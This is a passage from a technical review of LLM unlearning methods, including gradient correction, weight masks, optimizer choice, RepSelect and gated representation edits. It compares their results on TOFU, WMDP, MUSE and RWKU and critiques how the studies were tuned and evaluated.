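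The forgetting theorem also assumes that the unlearning loss has a lower bound. With a learning rate below $2/M$, GRU then either converges to a local minimum of that loss or gets stuck at a step where the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions and the corrected gradient is zero. If it gets stuck, the suggested remedy is to draw a new forget batch. NPO's loss has a lower bound but GA's doesn't, so the theorem doesn't cover GA, the base method that gained most from GRU in the experiments.

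The retention theorem gives conditions under which the retain loss after one step with GRU is no higher than after one step without it. The learning rate must be at most $2/M$, where $M$ is the maximum curvature of the retain loss, and the curvature must be at least $M(1 - \cos^2\varphi)$ in every direction. If the cosine is −0.40, the curvature in the flattest direction must be at least 84% of the maximum, and real networks are very unlikely to be so uniform. Even where the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that GRU does no more damage than the uncorrected step, so the retain loss may still rise.

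Curvature is one reason the retain loss might rise even after the correction. Suppose the retain loss in the two-weight example also grows by half the squared distance moved. The corrected step then raises it by 0.0225, much less than the 0.125 from the uncorrected step. But the increase recurs at each step, and GRU cannot reverse it unless the base loss includes a retain term.

The constraint also protects only the average loss on the retain set. In the example, $g_r = (1, 1)$ could be the average of the gradients (3, −1) and (−1, 3) from two retain questions. The corrected step leaves the average loss unchanged, but it raises the loss on the first question by 0.6 and lowers it on the second by the same amount. The constraint doesn't protect abilities that the retain set doesn't cover. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that TOFU's retain set, which consists of other invented authors, is a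 biased sample of what a model should keep.

The optimizer can also undo the correction. The proofs assume plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, which rescales each weight's update according to its past gradients. On its first step, Adam keeps only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by roughly the same amount. If $g_r = (2, 1)$, a corrected gradient of (−1, 2) is perpendicular to it, but Adam turns this into roughly (−1, 1), which conflicts with $g_r$ again because their inner product is −1.

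### Results on TOFU, WMDP and MUSE

On TOFU, Wang and colleagues added GRU to seven base methods, on two models and two splits. Utility rose in all 28 combinations, and forget quality rose or stayed the same. The table shows five of the seven methods on Llama-2-7B, with arrows from the score without GRU to the score with it. Forget quality is reported as a logarithm, so values closer to zero are better. The original model's utility was 0.63.

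| Base method | Log forget quality, 5% split | Utility, 5% split | Log forget quality, 10% split | Utility, 10% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | −16.93 → −3.52 | 0.00 → 0.52 | −14.37 → −12.19 | 0.00 → 0.31 |
| GradDiff | −13.48 → −12.42 | 0.55 → 0.56 | −13.92 → −11.78 | 0.39 → 0.54 |
| NPO | −10.91 → −9.96 | 0.49 → 0.54 | −8.70 → −2.51 | 0.29 → 0.46 |
| NPO with retain loss | −11.91 → −8.17 | 0.53 → 0.57 | −12.61 → −2.94 | 0.48 → 0.50 |
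| SimNPO with retain loss | −9.04 → −9.04 | 0.51 → 0.55 | −9.80 → −9.43 | 0.55 → 0.62 |

The published values appear to be natural logarithms of the p-value, which puts the usual threshold of 0.05 at −3.00. None of the 28 combinations reached this threshold without GRU, and six reached it with GRU. Three of the six were on the smaller model, Phi-1.5, on the 5% split, where NPO went from −11.91 to −0.93. The other three were NPO variants on Llama-2-7B on the 10% split. The largest improvement in the table, for GA on the 5% split, fell just short of the threshold.

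GRU helped most where the base method had no retain loss, because it brings in retain data that the base method lacked. On the 5% split it raised GradDiff's utility by only 0.01, perhaps because GradDiff's gradient already contained $g_r$. In a test of different values of $\gamma$ on Llama-2-7B, GradDiff gave exactly the same result with and without GRU when $\gamma$ was 0.8 or higher, apparently because there was no conflict left to correct. On the 10% split, which leaves more room for improvement, GRU raised GradDiff's utility from 0.39 to 0.54.

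GA with GRU did not clearly outperform plain GradDiff. On the 5% split, its forget quality was much better (−3.52 against −13.48), but its utility was slightly lower (0.52 against 0.55). On the 10% split, its forget quality was only a little better, and its utility was lower (0.31 against 0.39).

The gains on WMDP were smaller, and GRU didn't restore a model that had collapsed. GA alone cut Zephyr-7B's MMLU score from 58.1% to 24.7%, about the level of guessing, and GA with GRU left it at 28.5%. Adding GRU to GradDiff raised the score from 25.9% to 30.0%. NPO with a retain loss gave the best result. With GRU, its MMLU score rose from 47.2% to 50.3% and its biology score fell from 27.1% to 26.4%.

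On MUSE, every method scored 0 on questions about the forget set, with or without GRU. A retrained model scored 30.1, so they all removed far more than they needed to. On questions about the retained text, GRU raised the score of GA from 0 to 6.7 and that of NPO with a retain loss from 23.6 to 30.7. These scores are still far below the original model's 69.4, and none of these models would be much use in practice.

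GRU also works with RMU, whose loss acts on internal representations. On WMDP, adding GRU to RMU left the biology score at 26%, lowered the cybersecurity score from 31% to 28% and raised MMLU from 41% to 44%. But the RMU baseline was weak. Wang and colleagues had reduced its retain weight from 1,200 to 100 because the official code was unstable for them. Using the same model, Xiao and colleagues got 50.1% on MMLU and 28.0% on biology after unlearning biology with RMU alone.

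### Did the base methods get an equal search?

Wang and colleagues chose GRU's settings by grid search on validation data, with 12 values of $\gamma$ and 7 of $\tau$, for 84 combinations. They list fixed learning rates and training lengths for each benchmark but describe no comparable search for the base methods. Some of GRU's gain may therefore come from choosing the best of many attempts.

GRU's results depend heavily on $\tau$ and $\gamma$. With GA on the 5% split, setting $\tau$ to 0.001 left Llama-2-7B almost as it was before unlearning, with a utility of 0.63 and a log forget quality of −29.65. Raising $\tau$ to 10 lowered utility to 0.51 and raised log forget quality to −2.95. Wang and colleagues call this smooth control and take it as a sign of robustness, but it also means that $\tau$ largely determines the trade-off between forgetting and utility. A bad choice of $\gamma$ can make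 results worse than leaving GRU out. With $\gamma$ at 0.01, NPO with GRU had a utility of 0.47 and a log forget quality of −11.91, both below plain NPO's 0.49 and −10.91.

Two further experiments show that the gain isn't all due to tuning. In the first, Wang and colleagues tested clipping without the correction. GA's utility stayed at 0.00 and NPO's rose only from 0.492 to 0.497, while full GRU raised them to 0.515 and 0.537 respectively, so most of the gain comes from the correction.

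The second experiment used weight mixing to bring models trained with and without GRU to the same utility. It tested GA and NPO on Phi-1.5 at three levels of utility and on two splits, and the models trained with GRU forgot more in all 12 comparisons. At 90% of the original utility on the 5% split, GRU raised GA's log forget quality from −28.1, close to the original model's −28.8, to −15.2, and NPO's from −20.1 to −12.9. This is the paper's best evidence for GRU, because mixing alone could not have produced the gain. However, it comes from one small model, and none of the mixed models came near the −3.00 threshold.

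Wang and colleagues report no running times. Like GradDiff, GRU needs one more backward pass than GA, on the retain batch. It also has to keep the moving average in memory between steps and hold the forget gradient while it computes the retain gradient. In a model with 7 billion weights, each stored gradient takes 14 GB at 16-bit precision. GDR, an earlier correction method, needs even more memory because it stores gradients across epochs.

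### TRU: correction without a retain set

Wang and colleagues also propose task vector rectified unlearning (TRU) for cases where no suitable retain data exist. A task vector is the change in a model's weights after it trains on some data. Subtracting this vector from the original weights should undo what the model learned from that data. TRU computes a task vector $T$ for each forget example, or for each small batch if there are many examples, and uses the rest of the forget set as a substitute for the retain set.

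With $q$ as the gradient of the ordinary training loss on the rest of the forget set, GRU's reasoning leads to

$$\tilde{T} = T + \frac{\max(-T \cdot q,\ 0)}{\|q\|^2}\, q$$

TRU then scales every corrected vector to length 1, averages them and subtracts the average, multiplied by a chosen strength, from the original weights.

The formula printed in the paper has the task vector in place of the final $q$, so it can only lengthen $T$, not change its direction, and scaling to length 1 then undoes the lengthening. The printed constraint also has the opposite sign from the one that would protect the other examples. These may be misprints, but anyone using TRU should check the formula against the released code.

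While TRU removes one example, it protects data that is also due for removal. This makes sense if the examples have little in common except general language ability, because correcting each vector against the others should then preserve what they share and remove what is specific to each. The more facts the examples share, the weaker this argument becomes.

The results on TOFU include weighted gradient ascent (WGA), a variant of GA that gives less weight to tokens that already have low probability under the model. Each cell shows log forget quality, then utility.

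| Model and split | TRU | NPO | WGA | GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 5% | −7.34 / 0.53 | −10.91 / 0.49 | −7.75 / 0.44 | −16.93 / 0.00 |
| Llama-2-7B, 10% | −4.92 / 0.47 | −8.70 / 0.29 | −28.57 / 0.12 | −14.37 / 0.00 |
| Phi-1.5, 5% | −9.04 / 0.40 | −11.91 / 0.36 | −12.42 / 0.03 | −28.06 / 0.00 |
| Phi-1.5, 10% | −13.04 / 0.36 | −15.76 / 0.33 | −29.86 / 0.01 | −28.57 / 0.00 |

TRU is better than the other three on both scores in every row. Subtracting uncorrected task vectors reduced Llama-2-7B's utility to zero on both splits. TRU avoids this collapse, but it is unclear whether the correction or the scaling is responsible. With a retain set, NPO with GRU forgot better than TRU for Llama-2-7B on the 10% split (−2.51 against −4.92) at nearly the same utility.

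### Other ways to combine the two gradients

GRU changes the forget gradient only as much as it must. Other methods use the retain gradient more actively and try to lower the retain loss at every step. Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, proposed an early one, the normalized gradient difference (NGDiff). It scales both gradients to length 1 before adding them:

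$$g = \frac{g_r}{\|g_r\|} + \frac{g_f}{\|g_f\|}$$

Here $g_f$ is the gradient of the GA loss. If it is ten times as long as $g_r$, GradDiff follows it almost exclusively, while NGDiff gives the two equal influence. The inner product of $g$ with $g_r$ is $\|g_r\|(1 + \cos\varphi)$, and with $g_f$ it is $\|g_f\|(1 + \cos\varphi)$. Neither product can be negative, so a small enough step reduces both losses unless the gradients are exactly opposed.

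NGDiff also sets the learning rate automatically. Every ten steps, it measures the retain loss a short distance forwards and backwards along the update direction, fits a parabola to these two values and the current loss, and uses the step size at the parabola's lowest point as the learning rate.

Bu and colleagues tested NGDiff on the 10% split of TOFU, measuring both memorization and utility by ROUGE-L recall. On Llama-2-7B, NGDiff reduced memorization to 0.002 and kept a utility of 0.72. GradDiff forgot almost as well (0.011) but kept a utility of only 0.32, and NPO hardly forgot anything (memorization 0.71). On Falcon-1B, scaling by the losses instead of the gradients kept more utility than NGDiff (0.52 compared with 0.43), with slightly more memorization. The normalization helped even without the automatic learning rate. With a manually tuned rate on Phi-1.5, NGDiff kept a utility of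 0.61 and GradDiff 0.31, at similar memorization.

The case for correcting gradients instead of tuning a fixed retain weight depends on what happens during training, since unlearning runs are short and usually stop well before a minimum. They cite a result that the best solution for any fixed weight is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other model does better on one loss without doing worse on the other. In theory, a fixed weight can therefore do as well as a changing one, but the result applies only to the global minimum, which training may never reach. A model that has forgotten nothing can also be Pareto optimal.

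**PCGrad** (projecting conflicting gradients) comes from research on training one model for several tasks, where it corrects each task's gradient against the others. Xiao and colleagues treat retention as the main task, so they correct only the forget gradient, with the same formula as GRU, and then add the retain gradient. They apply the formula to each module of the network separately, so a conflict in one module doesn't alter the gradient in another, and each module in effect gets its own retain weight.

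They also propose **SAGO** (sign-align gradient optimization), which makes the decision for each weight $i$ separately:

$$g_i = \begin{cases} g_{f,i} & \text{if } g_{f,i}\, g_{r,i} \ge 0 \\ g_{r,i} & \text{if } g_{f,i}\, g_{r,i} < 0 \end{cases}$$

Each weight follows the forget gradient if its forget and retain gradients have the same sign, and the retain gradient otherwise. Each part of the update can have its own multiplier. The reasoning is that a weight whose gradients have opposite signs probably carries general knowledge, which forgetting should not disturb. A single retain coefficient for the whole network could not reproduce this rule, even if it changed during training.

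The two-weight example shows how the methods differ. Each row gives the approximate change in the losses after a step with a learning rate of 0.1. A fall in the forget loss means more forgetting. The sizes of NGDiff's changes aren't directly comparable with the others because NGDiff rescales the gradients.

| Rule | Combined gradient | Change in retain loss | Change in forget loss |
|---|---|---|---|
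| Forget gradient alone | (−2, 1) | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Plain sum, as in GradDiff | (−1, 2) | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| GRU | (−1.5, 1.5) | 0 | −0.45 |
| PCGrad | (−0.5, 2.5) | −0.20 | −0.35 |
| NGDiff | (−0.19, 1.15) | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| SAGO | (1, 1) | −0.20 | +0.10 |

SAGO's step raises the forget loss here, so the model relearns a little of what it should forget. Its rule ensures that no weight moves against the retain gradient but gives no such assurance for forgetting. In practice it does forget on average. Xiao and colleagues measured these mean cosines on the cybersecurity part of WMDP:

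| Method | Forget and retain gradients | Combined and forget gradients | Combined and retain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | −0.40 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| PCGrad | −0.52 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| SAGO | −0.35 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

When the two tasks have equal weight, SAGO aligns more closely with the retain gradient on average than PCGrad does. Xiao and colleagues state that this is always true, but there are counterexamples. If $g_r = (1, 1)$ and $g_f = (3, 1)$, the gradients don't conflict, so SAGO follows $g_f$ alone, which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the retain gradient. PCGrad adds the two gradients, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.95.

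GradDiff's row shows that all such measurements can mislead. Its combined gradient had a positive average cosine with the retain gradient, which suggests that the retain loss should have fallen, but MMLU still dropped from 59.8% to 55.6%. The retain gradient came from Wikipedia text, and improving on that text evidently doesn't protect everything that MMLU tests.

For the main comparison, Xiao and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B on WMDP and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on RWKU, a benchmark about real famous people. On RWKU, the model had to forget 50 people at once and still answer questions about related topics. Each cell below gives the forget score, where lower is better, followed by the retention score. For Zephyr-7B, these are percent accuracies on WMDP and MMLU. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both are ROUGE-L recall on RWKU. All three base methods include a retain loss.

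| Method | Biology / MMLU | Cybersecurity / MMLU | RWKU forget / related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 / 59.8 | 44.4 / 59.8 | 83.2 / 85.1 |
| GradDiff | 24.7 / 25.1 | 24.7 / 55.6 | 10.7 / 15.5 |
| GradDiff + PCGrad | 24.5 / 53.0 | 27.0 / 58.5 | 2.3 / 18.8 |
| GradDiff + SAGO | 26.0 / 54.1 | 26.2 / 59.7 | 3.9 / 32.1 |
| NPO | 30.5 / 38.2 | 31.8 / 46.8 | 8.9 / 13.1 |
| NPO + PCGrad | 32.9 / 55.4 | 30.8 / 57.5 | 3.0 / 28.4 |
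| NPO + SAGO | 30.0 / 56.0 | 29.6 / 58.5 | 5.4 / 41.7 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 / 26.7 | 31.4 / 51.4 | 9.0 / 44.9 |
| SimNPO + PCGrad | 28.7 / 56.4 | 31.1 / 57.9 | 13.3 / 53.5 |
| SimNPO + SAGO | 28.2 / 57.4 | 29.1 / 58.3 | 12.9 / 56.9 |

On WMDP, PCGrad accounts for nearly all of the gain. SAGO adds 0.4 to 1.2 points on MMLU, which would need repeated runs to confirm. On RWKU, SAGO beats PCGrad by 13.3 points with GradDiff and NPO, though with slightly weaker forgetting, and by 3.4 points with SimNPO. Correcting each module separately also helped modestly. With GradDiff on the biology task, MMLU was 53.0% with separate correction and 51.0% when PCGrad treated the whole network as one vector.

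Xiao and colleagues compared methods more carefully than Wang and colleagues did, because they first adjusted the weights of the two losses to match the forget scores as closely as possible. But they describe these adjustments as a way to match the baseline's forgetting, which suggests they didn't search for the baseline's own best settings. In the biology task, GradDiff and SimNPO had fallen almost to chance on MMLU, and a smaller forget weight might have prevented that. So some of the 30-point gap between SimNPO and its corrected versions may be due to a poorly tuned baseline. Like GRU, both corrections need memory for separate forget and retain gradients, an overhead that Xiao and colleagues mention but don't measure.

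Whether retention should come first depends on the purpose. Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2026) also reject the usual weighted sum and rank the two aims, but their method, BLUR, puts forgetting first. That order makes more sense if a developer must remove a dangerous capability before release, because SAGO and GRU both limit forgetting whenever it conflicts with the retain set. Neither order makes the forgetting deeper. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, conclude from their survey that gradient ascent leaves the underlying representations largely intact, and there is no reason to expect a correction that only removes or replaces part of the ascent step to change that.

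## Choosing which weights change and which optimizer changes them

Gradient correction changes the direction of a training step but usually still updates every weight, while a weight mask freezes some of them. If some weights matter more for the forget set than others, training only those might limit the damage to everything else. The optimizer determines how far each unfrozen weight moves for a given gradient.

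### How WAGLE chooses weights

Earlier methods located single layers or neurons, and *SIMU* (2025) notes that most were tested on models like BERT, which fill in missing words instead of generating text. *WAGLE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a component for LLMs that works with several base methods. It scores every weight once, before unlearning, and then trains only those with the largest scores.

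The score estimates how the forget loss would respond if one weight changed slightly and the model then readjusted to minimise the retain loss again. An exact answer requires the Hessian of the retain loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, which is far too large to compute for an LLM. Jia and colleagues assume that the loss has the same curvature $\gamma$ in every direction, which gives

$$S_i = \theta_{0,i}\, g_{f,i} - \frac{1}{\gamma}\, g_{r,i}\, g_{f,i}$$

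Here $\theta_{0,i}$ is the original value of weight $i$, and $g_{f,i}$ and $g_{r,i}$ are its forget and retain gradients. The product $\theta_{0,i}\, g_{f,i}$ is the score used by SNIP, a pruning method, and the rest accounts for the readjustment. The mask $m$ is 1 for the weights whose scores are largest in absolute value and 0 for the others. Training then minimises the usual loss at

$$m \odot \theta + (1 - m) \odot \theta_0$$

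where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so the frozen weights keep their original values.

The choice of $\gamma$ largely decides what the score measures. Jia and colleagues set it to $10^{-6}$ for TOFU and WMDP, $10^4$ for the Harry Potter books and $10^6$ for toxic replies. At $10^{-6}$, the retain part outweighs the SNIP part wherever the retain gradient exceeds a millionth of the weight. At $10^4$ it practically vanishes. Three invented weights show the effect:

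| Weight | $\theta_0$ | $g_f$ | $g_r$ | Size of score, $\gamma = 10^4$ | Size of score, $\gamma = 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 2,000 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.04 | 120,000 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 20,000 |

If the mask frees two of the three weights, the large $\gamma$ freezes C and the small one freezes A. But changing A would affect the retain set least, and B, which ranks first under the small $\gamma$, is the only weight with a gradient conflict. A small $\gamma$ therefore favours weights that matter to both sets. Jia and colleagues still found that forgetting on TOFU improved as $\gamma$ fell.

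WAGLE worked best when it left 80% to 95% of the weights trainable and froze the rest. It tended to select weights in the feed-forward (MLP) layers and in the value and output matrices of the attention layers. On a 7-billion-parameter model, scoring took about 4 minutes and unlearning took about 30.

### What the mask gained

Jia and colleagues combined WAGLE with GradDiff, NPO and a refusal method equivalent to IDK. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B-chat on the 10% split of TOFU. Each cell shows the average of four forgetting metrics, then the average of six utility metrics, and higher is better for both.

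| Base method | No mask | Random mask | LoRA | WAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.52 / 0.81 | 0.50 / 0.81 | 0.32 / 0.87 | 0.53 / 0.81 |
| NPO | 0.96 / 0.56 | 0.95 / 0.42 | 0.94 / 0.68 | 0.96 / 0.62 |
| IDK | 0.72 / 0.89 | 0.72 / 0.88 | 0.72 / 0.87 | 0.74 / 0.89 |

WAGLE improved average forgetting and average utility for all three base methods, but utility rose by more than two points only for NPO. With NPO, LoRA preserved more utility than WAGLE but produced slightly less forgetting. The forgetting average also gives higher scores to excessive forgetting, because none of its four parts uses a model trained only on the retain set as the target. In one published example, NPO answered a forget-set question with unreadable characters, with and without WAGLE's mask.

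The gains on WMDP were larger. With GradDiff, the mask raised Zephyr-7B's MMLU score from 44.6% to 55.3% and lowered its biology score from 33.9% to 32.2%. With NPO, MMLU rose from 37.5% to 50.3% and biology fell from 33.2% to 30.2%. However, the NPO runs also used different retain loss weights, 4 without the mask and 1 with it. The NPO baseline of Wang and colleagues reached 47.2% on MMLU without a mask, so better tuning might have produced much of the 13-point gain. Jia and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each task and method, and for WAGLE they also tuned the share of free weights.

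The WAGLE experiments on the other two tasks used only the refusal method. WAGLE lowered ROUGE-L on unseen Harry Potter prompts from 0.074 to 0.048 and one toxicity score from 0.092 to 0.067. General accuracy fell by at most about one point.

Later methods combine weight selection with other techniques. Ren and colleagues describe one by Kim and colleagues (2025) that freezes the weights most important to utility, applies gradient ascent to those tied to the forget set, and trains the rest on retained data. Another, by Hu and colleagues (2025), selects the parameters in which the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep are least entangled, and adds gradient projection.

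### Does it matter which weights change?

Methods such as WAGLE and *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) are based on the assumption that finding the right parameters helps. According to Ren and colleagues, *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) directly challenges this assumption. In controlled experiments, updating randomly selected regions of the network worked as well as updating the regions chosen by localization, which suggests that forgetting does not depend on any fixed set of parameters. *LACUNA* (2026) cites a similar result from Hase and colleagues, who found that targeting located parameters did not cause unlearning or model editing to succeed.

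WAGLE's random masks provide some support for this view. With GradDiff and IDK, they came within four points of WAGLE on both averages, but with NPO their utility was 20 points lower than WAGLE's. The test is also weak, because if both masks free 80% of the weights, the random mask frees on average 80% of the weights that WAGLE selected. Masks that free only 5% would overlap far less, so comparing them would be a much clearer test.

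Researchers who still localize can reply that the locating methods may have picked the wrong weights. *LACUNA* explains that this is hard to check because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, and treating one attribution method's answer as the truth only measures agreement with that method. *LACUNA* therefore fixes the storage location before the model sees the data, so researchers can compare the weights a method picks with the known location. However, knowledge steered into chosen weights may be easier to isolate than knowledge from pretraining. Shankar and colleagues conclude that targeted knowledge can be isolated only approximately in large models.

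Random updates may also suppress an answer without removing the original information, which may remain in the weights that did not change. An answer depends on computations in many layers, and a change in any of them can block it. So the location of an update may matter little for suppressing an answer but still affect how easily the answer returns.

### Second-order and simpler optimizers

First-order optimizers use only gradients. Second-order optimizers also use curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. To see why curvature might help, suppose that a model sits at the minimum of its total training loss. If we remove the forget set from that loss, the minimum shifts, and a single Newton step towards the new one is

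$$\Delta\theta = H_r^{-1} G_f$$

$G_f$ is the training gradient summed over the forget set, and $H_r$ is the Hessian of the retain loss, which is the loss on all the other data. The update is a gradient ascent step that moves farther where the retain loss is flatter.

SOUL, by Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024), applies this idea to LLMs. According to Ren and colleagues, it treats unlearning as a second-order adjustment and uses Sophia, an optimizer designed for pretraining, to approximate the Hessian. For each weight, Sophia keeps a running average $m_i$ of the gradient and an estimate $h_i$ of the curvature:

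$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, \text{clip}\left(\frac{m_i}{\max(\rho h_i, \varepsilon)},\ 1\right)$$

The constants $\rho$ and $\varepsilon$ control the scaling, and clipping keeps the ratio between −1 and 1. If two weights both have an average gradient of 0.2 but curvatures of 4 and 0.5, the ratios with $\rho = 1$ are 0.05 and 0.4, so the weight with lower curvature moves eight times as far.

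SOUL leaves the base loss unchanged, and Ren and colleagues describe it as effective across various loss functions and models. Sophia stores two values per weight, as AdamW does, so the main overhead is the time spent estimating curvature. It treats each weight separately, so its step only roughly approximates the Newton step. Shankar and colleagues write that the local approximations behind influence-based unlearning do not strictly hold in deep networks.

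*Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) reports that forgetting can last longer with simpler optimizers, which use less information about the loss, for example only the sign of each gradient. This appears to conflict with the use of sharpness-aware training for the same goal.

The argument for SOUL is about how well an update balances forgetting and utility, while *Downgrade to Upgrade* looks at whether the forgetting survives later changes to the model. Ren and colleagues call SOUL robust, but they mean that it works across loss functions and models. The two results would conflict only if the studies ranked the optimizers in opposite orders after models with equal forgetting and utility went through the same later training.

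### RepSelect and shared directions

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, filter directions within each weight matrix instead of selecting single weights. For one token, the gradient of an MLP weight matrix is the product of an input vector and an output-gradient vector, so harmful changes tend to run along whole rows and columns. In a small demonstration, they made a model forget that Paris is the capital of France and used a fact about Rome to decide what to filter. The damage to a fact about Madrid, as a share of the forgetting that carried over to a paraphrase of the Paris fact, fell from 33% to 5% when they filtered whole rows and columns.

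The strongest directions in the forget data mostly carry common words and broad topics such as "virus". In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the top 50 directions accounted for 36% of the variation in the retain data. Relearning, which is fine-tuning that restores forgotten content, also relies on these directions. Sondej and colleagues analysed part of each update and found that the top 50 directions accounted for 34% of that part for relearning, 33% to 41% for the baselines, and about 6% for RepSelect.

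RepSelect works as follows:

1. Train a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget set for one epoch, so that the model shows the unwanted behaviour openly.
2. With the adapter active, add up the GA gradients over the whole forget set without updating the model.
3. Remove the adapter and find the 512 strongest directions of each matrix's gradient by singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular components and gives the strength of each.
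4. On the input side and again on the output side, divide each component by its strength relative to the weakest of the 512.
5. Update the weights once with the filtered gradient.

Components with strengths of 100, 10 and 1 would end up at 0.01, 0.1 and 1, so the strongest becomes the weakest.

Sondej and colleagues tuned RepSelect and five baselines (GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL) with 30 trials each for every combination of three models and five forget sets. They allowed very little change on ordinary text (a KL divergence of at most 0.01), then fine-tuned the unlearned models on related forget data for ten epochs. After this attack, the reduction in answer probability that remained was 4 to 40 times as large for RepSelect as for the best baseline. For biology on Llama-3.1-8B, RepSelect lowered the probability per token from 0.160 to 0.017, and relearning raised it only to 0.033.

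These ratios partly reflect how little the baselines forgot under such a strict limit. NPO, for example, reached only 0.136 in the biology test before any attack. RepSelect's gains were uneven, and on replies about animal abuse the remaining reduction was about 13% per token.

There is little evidence that RepSelect works with different base losses. It uses the GA loss by default. Sondej and colleagues also tried the NPO loss in a multi-epoch version, because GA was unstable there, but found no gain over the single-step version. The two losses would hardly differ in the single-step version, since NPO's first step is the same as GA's when no adapter is active. They did not combine RepSelect's filter with IDK or RMU.

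RepSelect also differed from the baselines in its optimizer, using plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead of AdamW. SGD alone does not explain the result, since the same procedure without the filter failed to unlearn within the limit. AdamW is also worth avoiding here because it could restore the directions that the filter had weakened, just as it can undo GRU's correction.

Sondej and colleagues now recommend taking the directions from the retain set's gradient and dividing by the squared strengths. This approximates the curvature of the retain loss, as in the Newton step above. The variant was the best or nearly the best after relearning in every test, so using curvature does not in itself make forgetting shallow.

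### What to record

The same learning rate produces updates of different sizes under different optimizers. AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, while SGD moves it in proportion to its gradient. Sondej and colleagues searched rates from 0.005 to 0.5 for SGD on dense models, and from 0.0000001 to 0.00005 for the AdamW baselines. Freezing weights with a mask also changes the size of the update. If all the unfrozen weights move equally far, freezing 20% of the network shortens the update by 11%. If training also clips the gradient to a fixed length, the unfrozen weights may move further, offsetting this reduction.

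To separate these effects, a researcher should record:

1. The distance between the final and original weights, in total and for each layer.
2. Forgetting and utility across the full range of learning rates, with equal numbers of trials for every method.
3. The scores of an unmasked model scaled back to the same distance as the masked one. Weight mixing does this, because a share $\alpha$ of the unlearned weights multiplies the distance by $\alpha$.
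4. Results for several random masks that free the same share of weights in each layer.
5. Momentum, weight decay and clipping settings, along with a check that the frozen weights really stayed the same. AdamW's weight decay can shrink a weight even when its gradient is zero.
6. Results for both optimizers with and without the mask, each at its own best learning rate.
7. The same scores after a fixed amount of relearning.

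If the masked model forgets more than both the scaled-back model and the models with random masks at equal utility, the gain can be attributed to the choice of weights. A gain attributed to the optimizer should remain when both versions of the model have the same utility and have moved equally far from the original weights.

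## Adding a gate and a representation edit

A weight mask fixes in advance which parts of the network may change, and the changed weights then process every prompt. Gated Representation Unlearning (GRUN), which Ren and colleagues published in the Findings of ACL 2025, freezes all the original weights and instead applies a trained edit to the model's internal representations. A small gate estimates whether each prompt concerns the forget set, and a higher gate value makes the edit stronger.

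### What ascent-trained models do with the forget set

The design came from a study of models unlearned with GradDiff and NPO. Ren and colleagues divided TOFU's questions into three groups. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on two groups and then unlearned one of those two, so each model had a forget set, a retain set and a set it had never seen. If unlearning removes the data, the model should then treat the forget set like the never-seen set.

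In plots of the models' embeddings, the forget, retain and never-seen questions all overlapped before unlearning. Afterwards, the retain and never-seen questions still lay close together, but the forget questions had moved to a separate region.

Ren and colleagues measured the separation by dividing the distances within the forget and retain groups by the distance between the two groups. A lower ratio means a clearer separation.

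| Model and method | Separation ratio | ROUGE-L recall on the forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, GradDiff | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| Llama, GradDiff | 0.45 | 0.016 |
| Mistral, NPO | 1.72 | 0.127 |
| Llama, NPO | 3.21 | 0.197 |

Models with clearer separation reproduced less of the forget set. But there were only four models, and a stronger push during training could have caused both effects independently.

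The second experiment joined an ordinary question to one from the forget set, such as where the Eiffel Tower is and then who wrote an invented book. The unlearned models had answered the ordinary questions well when asked them alone, but adding the forget-set question moved the embedding of the whole prompt towards the forget set's region and made the ordinary answers worse. According to *SoK*, a later survey by Ren and colleagues, Thaker and colleagues had already seen this effect in their position paper.

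Ren and colleagues conclude that ascent-trained models use the forget set as a signal to suppress their output, much as models trained with IDK and RMU do by design. The double questions support this, because a model that had only lost one fact should still answer the Eiffel Tower question. The paper doesn't describe a control that attaches a never-seen question instead, which would have been useful because any double question may be harder to answer in full.

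Neither experiment proves that the answers are still in the network. A model could lose an answer and still place the question in a separate region, because unlearning changed how it represents the question. Showing that the answers survive requires extracting them, as two studies cited in *SoK* did. In one, a fragment of a forgotten question elicited the correct answer when the full question did not. In the other, attackers without access to the weights recovered 54% of the forgotten knowledge by adding optimised strings of text to the prompt.

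The plots have further limits. They use principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the two directions, out of 4,096 in these models, along which the data vary most. A gap in a plot is real, since projection can't create distance, but an overlap may hide a gap in another direction. The plots therefore can't show that the model treated the three groups alike before unlearning. Each plot has its own axes, so gaps in different plots aren't comparable. The plots also can't show whether the separation causes the suppression or only accompanies it.

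### The edit

GRUN builds separation and suppression into the network as two trained parts. The suppression part is representation fine-tuning (ReFT), a general method by Wu and colleagues (2024) that trains a change to a layer's output and leaves the weights alone. For a representation $h$ with $d$ entries, the edit is

$$\phi(h) = R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

and the layer passes on $h + \phi(h)$ in place of $h$. $R$ and $W$ are trainable matrices with $r$ rows and $d$ columns, $b$ is a trainable vector with $r$ entries, and $r$ is much smaller than $d$.

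The term $Rh$ gives $r$ coordinates of the representation, and $Wh + b$ gives their target values. The difference is the required change, which $R^{\top}$ converts back into a vector with $d$ entries. If the rows of $R$ are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, the edit sets these coordinates exactly to $Wh + b$ and leaves the part of the representation perpendicular to the rows unchanged.

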